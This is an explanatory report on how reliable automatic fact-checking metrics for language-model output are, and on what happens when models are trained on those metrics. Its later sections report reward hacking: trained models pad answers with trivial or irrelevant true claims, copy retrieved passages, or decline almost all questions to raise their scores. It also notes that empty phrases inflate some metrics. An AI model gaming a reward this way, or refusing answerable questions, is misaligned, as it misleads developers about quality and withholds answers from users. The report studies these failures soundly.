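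Godbole and Jia ran the same MiniCheck model with whole documents and with chunks of 500 tokens. Among claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single chunk, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. It always changed fewer than 5% in the other direction.

Many current models can read the whole document, so developers don't need to split it into chunks. But developers still use search to select passages from large collections, and the same problem arises if the search returns only half of the evidence.

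#### Long documents

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) ran six metrics, all based on small trained models, on summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers. They scored each summary sentence separately against the most similar source sentences and kept the highest score.

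Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side of the retrieved one often changed the scores of the same summaries a great deal. For summaries of court judgments, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 with the metric AlignScore and from 0.47 to 0.60 with MiniCheck, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 with SummaC-ZS.

Experts wrote the summaries of the science fiction stories, so most sentences in them are probably accurate. MiniCheck gave the summaries an average score of 0.11 to 0.19, while UniEval, which asks a language model yes-or-no questions, gave them 0.67 to 0.70. MiniCheck probably rejected many supported sentences, although the study has no human labels to confirm this.

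Mujahid and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways that should preserve their factual accuracy, such as paraphrasing or simplifying. MiniCheck's scores changed little, except after logically equivalent negations. UniEval's scores fell after such negations on all three kinds of document. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on the court judgments after several kinds of rewrite.

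In the stories and judgments, broad claims, which resemble many parts of the source, got lower scores than specific ones. Mujahid and colleagues take this to mean that the metrics become less reliable. Without human labels, however, they cannot rule out that broad claims are wrong more often.

### Harmless edits and real corrections

A good metric's score should change when a factual error is corrected, but not when a sentence is only reworded. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and five metrics based on smaller trained models.

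A simple classifier was trained to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. A summary counted as easy if the classifier was confidently right and as hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries, with the largest drops for the two oldest types and smaller drops for GPT-4o-mini, MiniCheck and UniEval.

Labeling errors may explain some of this drop. If someone wrongly labels an accurate summary that closely copies its source as unsupported, the simple classifier will confidently classify it as supported, and the summary will end up in the hard group.

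Next, Ramprasad and Wallace measured how much scores changed when people corrected errors in summaries with as few changes as possible, and compared this with the effect of harmless edits. QuestEval did not score the corrected summaries meaningfully higher. For the other trained metrics, adding a random sentence from the source often raised the score as much as correcting the error did.

Adding a true claim can reasonably cause some increase. If four of five claims are supported, adding a true one raises factual precision from 80% to 83%. But correcting the unsupported claim raises it to 100%, so the two edits should not have similar effects.

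The trained metrics also gave higher scores for text with no content. With four of the metrics, the fragment "the document discusses" alone scored on average more than 0.2 points higher than real summaries. Adding to the end of real summaries either this fragment or a sentence stating that the summary follows from the document raised their scores by 0.1 to 0.15. In one example, chosen for its large effect, the AlignScore result for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would change a rejection to an acceptance at the usual threshold. Models tuned to raise such a score could learn to add this kind of text.

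GPT-4o-mini was much more robust. It consistently preferred the corrected summaries and hardly reacted to the empty phrases.

#### Answers with more and more errors

In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions with known answers and had a language model write five versions of each answer. The first was an accurate paraphrase, and each later version changed more facts. In one example, the later versions moved the date of the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, then to 1781, and eventually replaced British rule with Spanish rule.

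A good score should fall with each step of added damage, so its correlation with the amount of damage should be close to −1. RAGAS's "factual correctness" metric had a Pearson correlation of −0.87. Six open models prompted to score the answers had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74.

This result provides little evidence about reference-free evaluation, because that RAGAS metric needs a reference answer. The test also suits the metric unusually well, because each step changes more facts from the correct answer and the metric counts how many still match. The different judge models don't explain the whole advantage, though. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.74 as a direct judge but −0.83 when it only split the text into claims and a small entailment classifier compared the claims.

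### Judging from memory

A general language model has often been trained on text about a claim's subject, so it can judge the claim without using the document. Ramprasad and Wallace tested for this with ConflictBank, which pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions, each supported by an altered document. A verifier that checks whether the document supports a claim should prefer the false version when it is given the altered document.

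Even when the documents were inaccurate, GPT-4o-mini usually scored the claim they supported higher than the true but unsupported one. It scored the true claim higher in about 3% of cases, while similar reversals occurred in 0.2% of cases when the documents were accurate. The average gap between supported and unsupported claims also narrowed sharply. Memory clearly affected the scores, but the abstract of the 2025 conference version of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* overstates this by saying that the model likely relies more on its memory than on the source. If it did, reversals should have been common.

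When a language model judges claims from memory instead of from the supplied evidence, its score can move closer to the answer's actual accuracy but no longer measure whether the evidence supports the claims. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims of the following kinds.

| | Passages support the claim | Passages don't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 10 |
| False | 5 | 5 |

The correct faithfulness score is 85%. A verifier that ignored the passages and relied on perfect factual knowledge would report 90%, the share of true claims. It would misjudge support for 15 claims, accepting 10 that the subject model did not get from the passages and rejecting five that the model copied correctly from passages that were wrong. A developer might then try to stop the model from fabricating claims when the problem was an outdated page.

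This is why GPT-4's verdicts in Vu and colleagues' multilingual tests could be true and still count as errors. Relying on the verifier's memory is a problem even for a developer who cares only about truth, because memory is least reliable for recent events and obscure subjects and is no help with a company's internal documents. If the verifier and the subject model have learned the same mistake, the verifier may also accept the claim despite a document that contradicts it.

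### Wrong and debatable labels

Some of the errors that benchmarks count against verifiers are errors in the human labels. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 claims from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. Four language models judged each claim, and other models checked the reasoning whenever a verdict differed from the label. For 344 claims, a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning seemed sound. The researchers examined these by hand and found that 117 labels were wrong, 159 were debatable, and the models were clearly mistaken in the remaining 68 cases.

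Debatable cases often depend on outside knowledge or on how precise a claim has to be. For example, a reader has to know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club, or decide whether a figure of 1,000.3 in a document supports a claim of 1,000.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the debatable claims produced ClearFacts, the benchmark in the earlier comparison of split and whole claims. These changes raised scores and altered the ranking. The table shows macro-F1 scores for prompts without worked examples.

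| Verifier | Original labels | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine verifiers compared. With worked examples, o1 reached 88.7, the highest score in the study.

The relabelling probably favours language models somewhat, because people reviewed a label only if at least one of four models disagreed with it. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with would have stayed in. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but other models may have similar tendencies. They also warn that the 16% share of wrong or debatable labels doesn't apply to the full datasets, since they filtered and rebalanced the claims first.

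Still, the labels limit what a benchmark score can show. On the original 1,749 claims, a perfect verifier would be marked wrong on the 117 with wrong labels and perhaps half of the 159 with debatable ones, and so score about 89% accuracy.

Cleaner labels made it easier to see that small verifiers are weak on complex claims. On claims from Hover, which require combining several facts, MiniCheck scored 74.9 and o1 with examples scored 85.3. On CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, they scored 59.3 and 75.1. Adding 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples to another small model's training data raised its scores from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, so part of this weakness came from the training data.

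### Verifiers in 2026

The top scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen only slightly. In November 2026, the best published system had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%, and the top five were within one point of each other. All five were "decision models", a new type of model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson also reached 79.5% with GauntletScore, a product their company sells. It combines two decision models with a general frontier model. They kept the models' identities secret, so nobody else can rerun the test, but they froze the system before the test and released every verdict.

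Their most useful result is a comparison of these models on 2,992 of the claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

On average, the frontier model no longer accepts too many claims. It caught about 80% of the unsupported claims, compared with about 67% for each decision model, but it wrongly rejected twice as many supported claims. The differences in balanced accuracy are small, and GauntletScore's lead over the frontier model isn't statistically significant. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) likewise found that a decision model and a frontier model tied on accuracy but made different errors.

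Newer general models also differ in how much evidence they require. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) gave several models 565 scientific claims with the matching abstracts and asked whether each abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or had insufficient evidence. GPT-5.4 tended to answer that the evidence was insufficient if the abstract left out a small detail, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to give a definite verdict. The much older GPT-4 was the most balanced, recognizing 81% of supported claims, 86% of contradicted ones and 74% of those that the abstract couldn't settle. GPT-5.4's stricter verdicts may be right if a claim counts as supported only when the abstract confirms every detail.

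Training can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *SEVA* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the share of unsupported claims that a verifier wrongly accepted on ClearFacts from 38.5% to 25.4%, but raised the share of supported claims it wrongly rejected from 31.8% to 35.9%.

Long documents are still harder to judge. Decision model A's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% for documents under 200 words to 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. GauntletScore's fell less, from 81.0% to 77.4%. The short and long documents come from different mixes of datasets, so length may not be the only cause.

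Evaluators also still miss single wrong details in long summaries. On AggreFact-CNN, where each "claim" is a summary of about three sentences, decision model A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly by checking one sentence at a time. It is unclear how much of this improvement is real, because the dataset's labels are unusually poor. *Averaging Bias* (2026) explains that for some of the dataset's sources, one marked error anywhere makes the whole summary unsupported. When Seo and colleagues reviewed a sample from the dataset, the number of summaries labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21.

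An evaluator with higher balanced accuracy can give a worse estimate of faithfulness. RAGTruth, by far the largest dataset in the benchmark, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones, so the correct faithfulness score is 92%. GauntletScore accepted 84.9% of the supported claims and caught 90.8% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. Its faithfulness estimate would be 79%, and only about a third of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Decision model A had a lower balanced accuracy, 85.8%, and missed about 150 more unsupported claims. But its estimate would be 87%, much closer to the correct score, and almost half of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

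## What happens when models are tuned to raise the score

Almost all the tests so far used answers from models that had not been trained on the evaluator's score. But developers also use these scores for training, usually through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the evaluator scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If one answer in a hundred gets a high score for a bad reason, it will barely affect the result of an ordinary test, but training can make such answers common. An evaluator that matches human judgments on 90% of ordinary answers may therefore match them much less often on answers from a model trained on its scores.

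*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this on a task where a program can compute the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model had to cite the reasons for its decisions. It trained on the verdicts of deliberately flawed verifiers, while an exact verifier also scored every output. In every repeat run, training on one overly lenient verifier gave a lower true score than training on the exact verifier, and the difference was significant in most runs. The model had learned to pad its answers, which did not show in its overall F1 score.

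### Padding an answer with easy claims

If a biography contains ten claims and the evidence supports six of them, its factual precision is 60%. If the model adds ten easy true claims, such as "she was a person" and "she had a career", the evidence supports 16 of 20 and precision rises to 80%, although all four errors remain. Adding 30 easy claims instead of ten would raise precision to 90%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that very poor biographies can get high scores this way. They wrote a few trivial or repetitive biographies, had Mistral 7B produce more, and fine-tuned models to write in the same style. They also built a filter, Core, which removes trivial and repetitive claims before they reach the verifier. The table shows the factual precision of Mistral's biographies.

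| Evaluator | Ordinary biographies | Trivial claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| FActScore with Core | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| SAFE with Core | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |

Even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, got a FActScore of 82.2% when trained to write trivial biographies. It scored only 35.4% with the repetitive style, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

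Core never keeps two claims if one implies the other. From "Lindqvist won the Berg Prize" and "Lindqvist won the Berg Prize in 1958", it would keep only one. To choose between claims, it gives each claim $c$ a weight based on how surprising it is, given a list $\mathcal{H}$ of statements that are true of almost anyone in the dataset, such as "this person exists":

$$w(c)=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[-\log p(c\mid h)\big]$$

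A small trained model estimates the probability $p(c\mid h)$. Core drops claims that the statements in $\mathcal{H}$ already imply and selects the compatible set with the highest total weight. In the prize example, it would keep the longer, more informative claim.

Jiang and colleagues also inserted errors into good biographies and then added trivial or repeated sentences. With enough of these sentences, the biographies with errors got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when the scoring used Core.

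These experiments show that padded text scores well, but not that training on the score would teach a model to pad, because these models learned padding from examples. The filter also lowered the SAFE score of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, and without human labels it's unclear whether the lower score is more accurate. Core also needs its optional relevance check, because true claims about the wrong subject can be both new and informative.

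### Saying less, declining and copying

A model can also raise its factual precision by leaving out claims. If it cuts the ten-claim biography to its one safest claim, precision rises from 60% to 100%. FActScore excludes refusals from its average, so declining the hardest prompts also raises the score.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a striking example when they tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual. One of them, KnowRL, gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

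$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

This is less than 1 whenever $p$ is below two thirds, so the model does better by declining. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 short questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the published gain. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

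Even a small reward for declining can have this effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question. On a hard question, the model may produce only wrong answers and refusals, and refusing then scores highest even if its reward is zero. In these cases, the scoring rule causes the problem, and the verdicts may be perfectly accurate.

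A system that answers from retrieved passages can also raise its score by copying them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to increase the share of its sentences that a MiniCheck model classified as supported by the passages, a measure close to RAGAS's faithfulness. They also tried two common safeguards, penalties for drifting from the original model and for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA.

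| Training | Faithfulness | Share of text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Faithfulness rose in all three cases, but the answers contained fewer of the correct details. Copying raises the score because a passage nearly always supports a sentence taken from it. In human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those the model wrote in its own words. The penalty for copying mostly led the model to decline to answer or to write sentences with so little content that the question alone supported them, such as "The song was released."

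Pham and colleagues got better results by rewarding a sentence only if it was in the model's own words, added something to the question, and was supported by the passages. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, human annotators judged 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. However, the new reward gives no credit for declining to answer, so the models also answered some questions that the passages couldn't settle.

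### Rewarding the number of claims

The usual repair for short answers is F1@K, the score that VeriFastScore also uses. In VeriScore, Song and colleagues count only supported claims towards the target $K$, so recall is $\min(S/K,1)$ for an answer with $n$ claims, $S$ of them supported. As long as $S$ is no more than $K$, the score simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{n+K}$$

With $K=20$, the ten-claim biography scores 0.40. Cutting it to one safe claim lowers the score to 0.10, while adding ten trivial claims to the original raises it to 0.80. F1@K therefore stops a model from gaining by saying less, but it increases the gain from padding, which doubled F1@K and raised precision by only a third.

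$K$ is also a poor measure of how much an answer should contain, because the median claim count depends on which models are in the test. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts from them, and have a language model rate each fact's relevance and importance. Recall is the share of important facts the answer covers. Trivial claims can't raise this recall unless they are on the list, but they can still raise precision.

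Jafari and colleagues conclude that models score much higher on precision than recall. Their results support this for biographies and one other dataset, but on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The absolute scores also look doubtful. No model scored above 14.1% precision on biographies, which suggests that the retrieved documents left out many true facts.

Rewarding coverage alone causes a different problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Qwen model on medical questions, each with a list of points that a good answer should contain. The answers became more complete, but also longer and less accurate, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 10.6% of the time. Adding a precision term, which counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary, raised that figure to 68.0%. Sentences that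 make the same point share the credit for it, so repetition doesn't raise the score. This method needs a list of required points for every question, which serves much the same purpose as a reference answer.

### A reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent several of these shortcuts with a single reward. For a correctly formatted answer $y$ to question $x$, it is

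$$\mathcal{R}(y\mid x)=\frac{S}{n+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

A sped-up version of VeriScore supplies $S$ and $n$. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when there are no claims. The second term rewards detail, because a model can reach perfect precision far more easily with one correct fact than with 50. It uses a logarithm so that each further claim adds less. The third term adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above $y_{\text{ref}}$, which is the original model's answer rather than a known correct one.

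Chen and colleagues added the third term because precision and detail together still reward irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no overall preference.

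| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest VeriScore precision but the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. Chen and colleagues found that it had inflated its scores with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Their main model leaves out the detail term by setting $\lambda$ to 0.

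Training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, probably because the 1 in the denominator makes the first term 0.5 for an answer with one supported claim but 0.9 for an answer with nine.

The main model's gain of 23 points in precision is large, and the win rate suggests that the answers did not get worse overall. But the study has no human validation. The final evaluation used different language models from the training reward but the same VeriScore procedure, so it would have accepted the same true but irrelevant claims.

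### Five training methods compared

Amatya and colleagues compared this method, which they call FactGRPO, with KnowRL, FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH. They first tried to reproduce each method in its original setting and did not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They still found some gains. For example, FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from.

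They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and tested the results on 495 biographies, 253 factual instructions (Alpaca-Fact), and two sets of short questions. No method significantly beat the untrained model overall, with two small exceptions on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH's precision was significantly higher, but its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's F1@K was 0.017 higher, but this gain was no longer significant when K changed from 20 to 23.

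This is weak evidence against FactGRPO as Chen and colleagues designed it, because Amatya and colleagues used only about a tenth of the published amount of training. In an independent test reported in *Only Say What You Know*, training on a VeriScore reward raised average F1@K from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.7 points for Qwen3-14B, but slightly lowered it for two smaller Qwen models. That test didn't check whether the extra claims were relevant.

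#### Irrelevant claims

In Amatya and colleagues' test, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. A version trained without the relevance term answered a question about the garden designer Diego Suarez with a statement that it had no information about him and a description of what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. The full reward would have scored it about the same, because the relevance term is worth at most 0.1.

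Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a flaw in the reward. The reward does favor such answers, but their data don't show that training made them more common in biographies. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and in up to 46% of those from the other methods that wrote long answers. The untrained model averaged about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, and FactGRPO about 1.1. FactGRPO's reward also stayed nearly flat during the short training run, so the model had hardly learned to exploit it.

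For all the models that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. FactGRPO's precision fell the most on Alpaca-Fact, from 62.4%, the highest of any model, to 47.1%, below the untrained model's 49.1%.

#### Evidence, K and the judge

Other choices in the evaluation changed the scores more than the training methods did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results supported. FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

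Changing $K$ had a large effect on F1@K for the same answers. The untrained model's biographies scored 0.442 with $K=5$, the median in a group that included several versions of FAITH, and 0.331 with $K=29$. Most of the trained models scored within 0.03 of the untrained one at any given $K$, so scores from studies with different values of $K$ are not comparable.

The choice of judge affected the results even on the short questions, which had reference answers. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. When run repeatedly on the same answer, VeriScore extracted an identical list of claims less than half the time.

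### A human audit of VeriScore

To check VeriScore, two of the study's authors judged whether the search results supported each of 300 claims from these answers, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

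VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. If it accepted 40 of 100 claims and made errors at these rates, the search results would support about 39 of the accepted claims and 21 of the rejected ones, so the correct precision would be 60% instead of 40%. This estimate is rough because the audit deliberately included similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the error rates cover only claims on which both annotators agreed.

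Such errors could also distort training. A model trained on VeriScore's verdicts would lose reward for many claims that the evidence supports, and could learn to state facts that are easier to confirm instead.

The audit also found that the relevance filter removes too much. Where the annotators agreed, the filter was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Filtering lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, so irrelevant claims had inflated the scores by at most that much.

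## When the scores can stand in for human judgement

A biased score can still be useful for comparing systems. VeriScore probably underestimates precision, as its human audit suggests, but a developer might still be able to use it to tell which of two systems is more accurate if it makes mistakes at similar rates on both.

### How verdict errors can reverse a ranking

As in the discussion of balanced accuracy, let $a$ be the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of a system's answers is correct, its average score will be

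$$q=a\,p+b\,(1-p)$$

The table shows what happens if the evaluator accepts 95% of correct answers from both systems.

| System | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 58% | 30% | 67.7% |
| Weaker, with equally obvious errors | 42% | 30% | 57.3% |
| Weaker, with more plausible errors | 42% | 60% | 74.7% |

If the evaluator accepts 30% of both systems' wrong answers, the scores are in the right order, but the gap shrinks from 16 points to 10.4. If the weaker system's errors are more plausible and the evaluator accepts 60% of them, the weaker system scores 7 points higher than the stronger one.

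For two systems with the same $a$ but different rates of false acceptance $b_1$ and $b_2$, the difference between the scores is

$$q_1-q_2=(a-b_1)(p_1-p_2)-(b_2-b_1)(1-p_2)$$

The subtracted term is how much the weaker system's score rises because its errors are more convincing. In this example, the order reverses once $b_2$ is above 0.48. Systems with similar accuracy are much easier to misrank, and if 58% and 56% of their answers are correct, a $b_2$ of 0.33 is enough to reverse the order. A ranking is therefore trustworthy only if the evaluator's error rates are similar for all the systems, and the closer the systems are in accuracy, the more similar the error rates have to be.

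An evaluator's error differs between the systems it scores. FActScore's LLaMA ensemble, for example, was almost exactly right on average for ChatGPT but scored PerplexityAI 10 points too low. The difference is likely to be larger if a developer has trained one of the systems on the evaluator's score, because that training rewards errors that the evaluator marks as correct.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that two LLM judges ranked the less accurate of two models higher on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, and the confidence intervals clearly excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong answers when Gemma 3 had written them. The difference $a-b$, which is 1 for a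 perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

Judges this weak are an extreme case, but a milder version of the problem appeared on the math questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy there was only 0.3 points higher than the other model's, and the judges' error rates did not differ significantly between the two models. The raw scores still put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

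This can happen even when the evaluator agrees closely with people. On the stronger system's answers in the example above, the evaluator would agree with perfect human labels 84.5% of the time and have a kappa of 0.67, which researchers usually call "substantial" agreement. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges comparing systems that were equally good. A test at the usual 5% level should wrongly report a difference in 5% of these comparisons, but with yes-or-no verdicts it could do so in about 37%, even at a kappa of 0.81.

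With graded scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This happened at high agreement because a judge with little random error produces narrow confidence intervals, which make even a small bias towards one system look statistically significant. Arawjo built these judges to be biased, so the 37% is not an estimate for ordinary ones. The result still shows that an agreement figure can't justify running a significance test on raw scores.

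### Why correlation with human scores can mislead

Developers often choose an evaluator by checking how well its scores correlate with human ratings of their own system's answers. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) used this method at the telecoms company Orange and found a problem with it.

Employees wrote 96 questions in French about a company's internal documents, and wrote reference answers to the questions that the documents could answer. A retrieval system using GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and two people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for factual correctness and relevance. Their ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.85. Brabant then scored the answers with metrics from four software libraries, including Ragas and DeepEval.

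The four metrics called "faithfulness" or "hallucination", which don't use the reference answer, correlated only weakly with the human ratings. This would be expected if faithfulness and correctness are different things. The raters weren't asked to judge faithfulness, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the metrics measure it badly. Metrics from the RAGChecker library that compare the answer with the reference correlated very strongly with the ratings, and even METEOR, an old metric based on matching words, did surprisingly well.

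RAGChecker's "claim recall" had a suspiciously high correlation, almost 0.7, with the ratings of the system's answers, even though it never uses those answers. It measures only how much of the reference answer the retrieved passages contain. A more direct measure of search quality, the share of the relevant text that was retrieved, had a correlation of only 0.35. With 96 questions, both figures are uncertain by 0.1 to 0.2, but Brabant doubts that search quality alone could explain the higher one.

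A likely explanation is that some questions are easier than others. Suppose systems A and B each answer an easy question and a hard one. People rate A's answers 5 and 3, and B's answers 4 and 2. A metric that measures only question difficulty gives both answers to the easy question 0.9 and both answers to the hard one 0.4. Its correlation with the four human ratings is 0.89, but it gives A and B identical scores, so it is useless for choosing between them.

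A study of a single system can't detect this, because each question has only one answer. Brabant therefore recommends testing metrics on at least two systems. The developer can then check, for each question, whether the metric gives the higher score to the answer people prefer, which removes the effect of difficulty. A low correlation on one system still suggests that the metric doesn't measure what the raters were judging.

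### How reliable the human labels are

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, especially about specialist claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims from long research reports written by AI search agents, on topics in which the specialists had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were report sentences that the researchers had altered to contain an error, such as a misread finding or a missing qualification.

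The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of those claims were false, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The experts must have mislabelled at least about a quarter of the false claims, even if they got every true one wrong. The inserted errors may have been harder to spot than typical ones, so the experts were probably more accurate on ordinary claims.

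The experts' labels became more accurate when AI fact-checking agents challenged them. In each of three further rounds, an agent judged the same claims and gave its reasons. Where it disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the evidence on both sides and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%, as the agents became stronger.

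When the experts and the agent disagreed, the experts usually settled on the correct label rather than simply deferring to the agent. In the first of these rounds, the expert was wrong and the agent right on 28% of the hidden claims, and the experts corrected four fifths of those labels. The expert was right and the agent wrong on another 16%, and the experts kept the correct label about five times out of six. But they corrected none of the 11% of claims where both were wrong, because reviewing disagreements can't fix an error that the expert and the agent share.

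The procedure takes fairly little time once the initial labels exist. The whole benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. For the test claims, the initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the three rounds of review took the rest.

The existing evaluators SAFE and VeriScore, both using GPT-4.1, labelled only 55.9% and 52.5% of the claims in the resulting benchmark correctly. The published rates imply that about 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate than either evaluator. Their main weakness was rejecting supported claims. SAFE accepted only 41% of these, and VeriScore 37%. Evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a paper, and the short search snippets these methods use rarely contain it.

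Huang and colleagues' own evaluator, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% with the same model. That comparison favors DeepFact-Eval, because versions of it were the agents in the last two rounds of review and so helped shape the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit a benchmark to the agents' style of reasoning, and they plan to have experts recheck the benchmark.

They also used DeepFact-Eval to look for wrong labels in older benchmarks. After they reviewed its disagreements with the labels, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. As with ClearFacts, reviewing only the disagreements misses wrong labels that the evaluator agreed with, so its true accuracy is probably somewhat lower than these revised figures.

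### Correcting an average with labelled answers

If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, solving the formula for the score gives the true share of correct answers:

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

A score of 67.7% with $a=0.95$ and $b=0.30$ becomes $(0.677-0.30)/0.65=58\%$. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. "True" here means that the labellers would call the claim true, so if they accept too many false claims, the corrected score will be too high.

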